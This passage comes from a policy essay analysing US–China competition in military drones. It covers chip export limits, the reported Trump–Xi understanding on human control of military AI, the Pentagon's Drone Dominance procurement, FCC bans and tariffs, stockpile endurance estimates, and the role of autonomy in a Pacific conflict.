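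Chip restrictions protect the American lead in data centres more than any lead in drones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 is a data-centre chip, whereas Russian and Ukrainian drones use Nvidia's small Jetson processors. Russia gets these through grey-market suppliers despite sanctions, and Chinese buyers could probably do the same.

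A lead in large models is more useful at headquarters than on drones. According to an official cited by Steckler, Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, helped analysts go from processing fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and to 5,000 after Claude was added. These figures don't measure whether the targets were the right ones. Large models can also help engineers write drone software and generate synthetic training images, so some of the American advantage should reach drones indirectly.

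### What Washington and Beijing said about human control

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne reported that Bessent also said SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

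The Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) report that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI always under human control. They don't mention an agreement on military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised the leaders' differences and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

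A narrower but clearer understanding came earlier, in November 2024, when the White House stated in writing that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Both governments have avoided wider commitments on conventional weapons. They declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, although the Chinese delegate there promoted "human-centered" military AI.

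Bessent's two phrases would affect drones very differently. A rule that a human must take part in "any" military decision would allow terminal guidance, because the pilot picks the target, but would probably prohibit a swarm that picks its own targets. If the rule covered only "major military actions", an officer could order 96 drones to attack and let the software choose every target.

Either rule would be hard to check. A drone that follows a target its pilot selected can look identical to one that selects targets itself, and a software update could turn one into the other. Jamming also gives both militaries a reason to have humans decide at launch, before anyone has seen the target.

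## What the United States must do to keep a military edge

American policy has so far concentrated on hardware. The government is buying more drones, shutting out foreign ones and trying to bring the parts industry home. Donald Trump set this direction on 6 June 2025 with an executive order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance". Under the order, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, federal agencies are to favour American-made drones, promote their export and widen the armed forces' access to them. The aviation regulator is also to allow routine commercial flights beyond the operator's sight. That could help the military too, because a company that also sells to farmers and delivery firms can spread its costs over more drones, as DJI does.

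### Large, steady orders

A manufacturer that expects to sell a few hundred drones a year has little reason to pay for moulds and machines or to buy parts in bulk. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program aims to make that spending worthwhile for makers of small one-way attack drones. In its solicitation for the second phase, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, describes an "advanced market commitment", in which it announces quantities and prices up front. Companies then compete in trials called Gauntlets, where military operators fly the drones, and the highest scorers receive orders. The program has four planned phases, about six months apart.

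Published targets for the programme differ. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025), an official Pentagon article, gives both "some 300,000" and approximately 340,000, for $1 billion. *Pentagon seeking industry input ahead of launching $1B drone dominance program* (Maher, 2025) reports that the request sent to industry that week was for more than 200,000 by 2027. The clearest target comes from two officials in charge of the programme, who told the Senate in February 2026 that they intended to buy over 200,000 by January 2028, with $1.1 billion (West and Metz, 2026, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*). That is the figure to use, since officials have repeated it and their later statements omit 340,000. The larger number has also become harder to afford, because the planned price per drone in the last phase rose from $2,300 in December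 2025 to about $3,000 by June 2026.

The Pentagon ordered 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that it planned to buy about 60,000 more from the winners of the second. Deliveries have been slower than planned. Companies were originally scheduled to produce the first 30,000 between February and July 2026, but by mid-June the military had accepted a first batch and suppliers had shipped nearly 2,000 more, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

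The drones seem to be improving. Only 24% of those in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometres, while all 11 models that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the first figure is for individual drones and the second is for models.

The main objection to the programme is that demand is steady for the industry but not for any one company. Each phase is a new competition, and the number of winners is due to fall from 12 to between three and five. A first-phase winner that builds a factory could have nothing to make in it a year later. Competition keeps prices down but makes the factory a riskier investment. The orders are also small by wartime standards. Ukraine has the capacity to make 5 million FPVs a year, and at that rate 90,000 drones would take less than a week.

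### Bans on foreign drones

Most devices that use radio need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List, which makes them ineligible for new authorisations. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) cites the risk that a foreign drone could collect sensitive data or that somebody abroad could disable it through a software update. It also argues that American drone makers can't meet wartime demand if they rely on foreign parts.

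The ban stops new models, but shops can still sell models authorised earlier, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains. In July 2026 the FCC proposed ending these sales for nine companies, including XAG, which makes farm drones. Even then, owners could keep flying the drones they already had, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026).

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026) exempts products on the Pentagon's vetted "Blue UAS" list and those made in the United States with domestic components worth more than 65% of the total component cost. Edwards (2026) reported in *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* that the FCC has since extended its exemptions to 2028. The 65% rule measures cost, which is a poor guide to dependence because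 a Chinese magnet barely affects the percentage even when the motor can't run without it.

The Pentagon applies stricter rules to its own purchases. For the second phase of Drone Dominance, West and Metz expected to exclude motors and batteries from "covered countries", a legal category that includes China. This rule is better aimed at component dependence than the FCC's because it specifies the critical parts.

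A ban removes a competitor without supplying a replacement. American police forces and businesses that can't buy a new DJI model face prices several times higher, and some will keep old drones or do without. The ban also gave Beijing a reason for the export controls it announced in August. The argument about data is stronger, but it justifies banning only drones from countries that might misuse the data, so it doesn't explain why a British or Japanese drone should need an exemption.

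### Tariffs

On 13 August 2026 Trump added tariffs on imported drones and their parts. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) sets a 100% duty on drones with a take-off weight above 25 kilograms, drones with thermal cameras, docking stations and some critical parts. The duty on other small drones is 25%. These duties began on 3 September, and a 25% duty on further parts follows on 9 February 2027. The duty is at most 15% on drones from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland, and 10% on British ones, if substantially all their critical components and technology come from the United States or those partners.

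The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, doubts that the drone tariff will work. *Are Trump’s drone tariffs flying blind?* argues that a tariff only changes relative prices. By itself, it doesn't build a factory, find a second supplier or stop a drone from sending data abroad. The drone tariff also taxes imported parts that American drone makers need, and it has no end date. CEI cites research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found that having several suppliers generally makes a supply chain more resilient than moving production home does.

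The government's answer is in the proclamation, which came before CEI's article. The Commerce Department found that cheap imports and unfair trade practices discourage American firms from investing, so making imports more expensive should make investment more attractive. The delay on parts is meant to give suppliers time to start production. A company with an approved plan for an American plant can also import drones, parts and machinery free of these duties, in volumes that match the plant's expected output. The duties have no end date, but the commerce secretary must report on the market within 120 days, by 11 December 2026, and can recommend changes.

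Judging by prices, the incentive seems weak. A $5,000 DJI drone with a thermal camera would cost at most $10,000 after a 100% duty, and comparable American drones start at that price. A $2,000 model without a thermal camera would cost $2,500 with a 25% duty. The $70 Chinese set of flight and speed controllers described earlier would cost about $88 with a 25% duty and $140 with a 100% duty, still less than the $180 set that complies with Pentagon rules. Older duties add to these prices, but this tariff alone leaves many Chinese products cheaper.

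The relief for companies that build plants looks more useful because it rewards construction directly, but it lasts only during construction. Once the plant opens, its owner must pay duty on any parts it still imports, just when it will need them most. CEI is right that the tariff does nothing for data security and mostly right about capacity, though the policy includes relief as well as a tariff.

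### Making the parts at home

Drone orders can support some parts factories but not others. If the Pentagon buys 200,000 quadcopters, it will need 800,000 motors, enough to interest a motor manufacturer. West and Metz warned that the first order could strain parts makers and said two Pentagon offices would deal with shortages as they emerged.

Magnets are different because, by CSIS's figures, 200,000 quadcopters would use only 4 to 12 tonnes of them over the whole programme, far too little to keep a magnet plant in business.

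The small quantity also makes a reserve practical. Twelve tonnes of magnets would fit on one lorry, and the government could buy them long before an American plant opened. CEI lists reserves of critical inputs among the possible alternatives to tariffs, without endorsing any of them. Battery cells are harder to store because they lose capacity with age, so somebody would have to use and replace the stock. The United States would still depend on China once a reserve ran out, but the reserve would cover some of the years it takes to build new plants.

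### Production with allies

Allies already make some of the drones the Pentagon wants. Skycutter, a London company, won the first Gauntlet by about 12 points, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Its winning drone, made with the Ukrainian firm Skyfall, uses a fibre-optic cable about 20 kilometres long, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Buying from such companies gives American forces combat-tested designs and a second source if an American supplier fails.

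The American tariff favours allies, but the FCC's ban treats their drones as foreign unless the government exempts them. Selling to allies became easier on the day of the tariff proclamation, when Washington relaxed export controls on some drones that aren't designed for military use. Those that can fly for at least three hours and 300 kilometres remain under tighter control, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm.

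Allied production doesn't remove dependence on China if the allies buy Chinese parts, and avoiding those parts raises the allies' costs too. Taiwan's drone makers face high costs for this reason, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) note in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Taiwan would also be a poor wartime supplier, because a Chinese blockade could stop its exports. European factories would be safer but much farther from the fighting.

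### How long would 300,000 drones last?

*Strategic Sufficiency* estimates how many small drones American forces would need in a war with China. The paper refers to Pentagon requirements, but it comes from the Loomis Accelerator, a project at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

Its "attrition rate" is the share of the drones required each day that the enemy destroys or prevents from working. In a major war lasting 45 to 180 days, American forces would need 2,100 to 6,500 drones a day and lose 27.5% to 41% of them, or 575 to 890 a day in the optimistic case and 1,720 to 2,660 in the pessimistic one. The percentages apply to each day's requirement, not to the whole stock of 300,000 drones.

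The table divides three drone stockpiles by those losses, assuming no new production. The 90,000 figure combines the first order with the planned second one, 200,000 is the current target, and 300,000 is the older headline figure. The last row assumes that every drone is lost on its first flight.

| Drones lost per day | 90,000 last | 200,000 last | 300,000 last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 575 (lowest estimate) | 157 days | 348 days | 522 days |
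| 890 | 101 days | 225 days | 337 days |
| 1,720 | 52 days | 116 days | 174 days |
| 2,660 (highest estimate) | 34 days | 75 days | 113 days |
| 6,500 (none return) | 14 days | 31 days | 46 days |

A stock of 300,000 drones would outlast a six-month war in the optimistic case but not in the pessimistic one, where 180 days at the highest rate would use up almost 480,000. If companies took six months to make the 150,000 drones planned for the last phase, they would deliver about 820 a day, roughly enough to replace losses in the optimistic case but less than a third of the highest estimate.

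The type of drone matters as much as the total. The Drone Dominance Program buys attack drones, but nearly half of the drones in the Stimson estimate are for reconnaissance. Strike missions need only 300 to 1,000 drones a day, so 300,000 attack drones would last at least 300 days even if every drone sent on a strike were lost. The force could still run short of drones to find targets.

These results depend on the daily figures, which look unreliable. The loss rates for individual missions are mostly round numbers such as 20%, 30% and 40%, which suggests they came more from judgment than from measurement. The calculation also assumes that the drones are within range of the enemy when the war starts.

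### Pacific distances and the case for cheap mass

The Pentagon tested its long-distance FPVs at 15 kilometres, so an American unit in Japan or on a ship outside the Taiwan Strait couldn't reach an invasion fleet with them.

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) therefore argues that the United States needs drones with more range and endurance, which will cost more than those used in Ukraine. CNAS studied three recent wars and ran a tabletop exercise on a war over Taiwan. It recommends large numbers of "good enough" long-range drones, a smaller number of stealthy ones to find targets, and possibly stocks of short- and medium-range drones placed on Taiwan before a war. Those stocks would solve the transport problem, but CNAS warns of geopolitical risk, since Beijing might treat their arrival as a provocation.

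Longer-range drones cost more, so the same budget buys fewer of them. $1.1 billion buys 220,000 drones at $5,000 each, but only 22,000 at $50,000, a price chosen only for illustration. The $50,000 drones could still be cheap enough to lose for a force that otherwise fires missiles costing millions, but commanders couldn't use them as freely as Ukrainian units use first-person-view (FPV) drones.

Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that large numbers of cheap drones suit Taiwan better than the United States. Their plan divides the approach to the island into zones. Long-range drones attack ships from 80 to 40 kilometres offshore. Between 40 and 5 kilometres, sea mines slow the landing craft while one-way attack drones hit them. Short-range drones cover the last 5 kilometres and the beaches. An FPV drone with a 15-kilometre range, launched from the shore, would be useful in the final zone and part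 of the one before it. Unlike Taiwanese troops, most American troops would not already be there to launch it.

The Stimson report, by contrast, recommends more drones light enough for one person to carry, which by its calculation received only 12.6% of the Pentagon's aerial drone funding in the 2025 budget. Small units scattered across Pacific islands could launch them from places that China can't predict. That is a good case for using them for reconnaissance and self-defence wherever American troops are, but a less convincing one for using them to sink a fleet more than 100 kilometres away.

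Some longer-range drones are now in service. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) shows a LUCAS, a low-cost one-way attack drone, that took off from the deck of a warship. Launching from a ship can shorten the distance a drone must fly, if the ship can survive close enough to launch it. The Air Force also wants 500 collaborative combat aircraft, more expensive uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters, by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Pettyjohn and Campbell report that Xi Jinping expects the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, though they call this an internal benchmark and not a date for war.

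All this weakens the case for matching China drone for drone, which the United States probably couldn't do anyway. The number of drones it needs depends on how many ships it has to hit and how well defended those ships are, not on how many quadcopters China makes. The number of Chinese drones matters more directly for defence, because each incoming drone needs something to stop it. The Pentagon seems to have put defence first in the Middle East. Of the roughly 25,000 systems it delivered there in 2026, more than 24,000 were for countering drones and about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

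The number of drones a country can build still matters, however. CNAS warned in 2024 that Ukraine kept inventing new ways to use drones, but Russia then adapted and produced more. A better American drone could lose its advantage in the same way if the United States can build it only slowly.

### Autonomy in place of numbers

Better autonomy could let the United States do more with fewer drones, and it would draw on the American lead in AI. Scoring 1,000 hits would take about 1,300 drones with terminal guidance or 6,700 without it, based on the midpoints of the success rates Steckler cites. That saving would be worth much more on a costly long-range drone than on an FPV, because the guidance module would be a smaller part of the price.

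The Pentagon is gradually moving in this direction. West and Metz said that later Gauntlets would add more jamming of communications and navigation, and they expected companies to need features that reduce the operator's mental workload. These changes should favor drones that can finish an attack after losing their link, but they don't require swarms that choose their own targets.

Autonomy helps most against jamming and less against guns and interceptors. If a ship can shoot down 20 drones in one attack, even perfect software won't get a group of 20 through. The attacker needs at least 21, and more if some miss. Drones that coordinate could arrive together from several directions and make the defenders' job harder, but the attacker would still need a minimum number. CNAS therefore wants affordable attack drones with fairly simple autonomy, in large enough numbers to overwhelm the Chinese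 navy's air defences.

Ships are a good first target for such software. They are large, slow and easier to pick out against water than a tank is among trees, so a drone could use a cheaper camera and chip. Choosing the right ship is harder, because the PLA plans to supplement its own transports with requisitioned civilian vessels. A drone that has lost contact with its operator would have to distinguish a ferry carrying troops from one carrying civilians.
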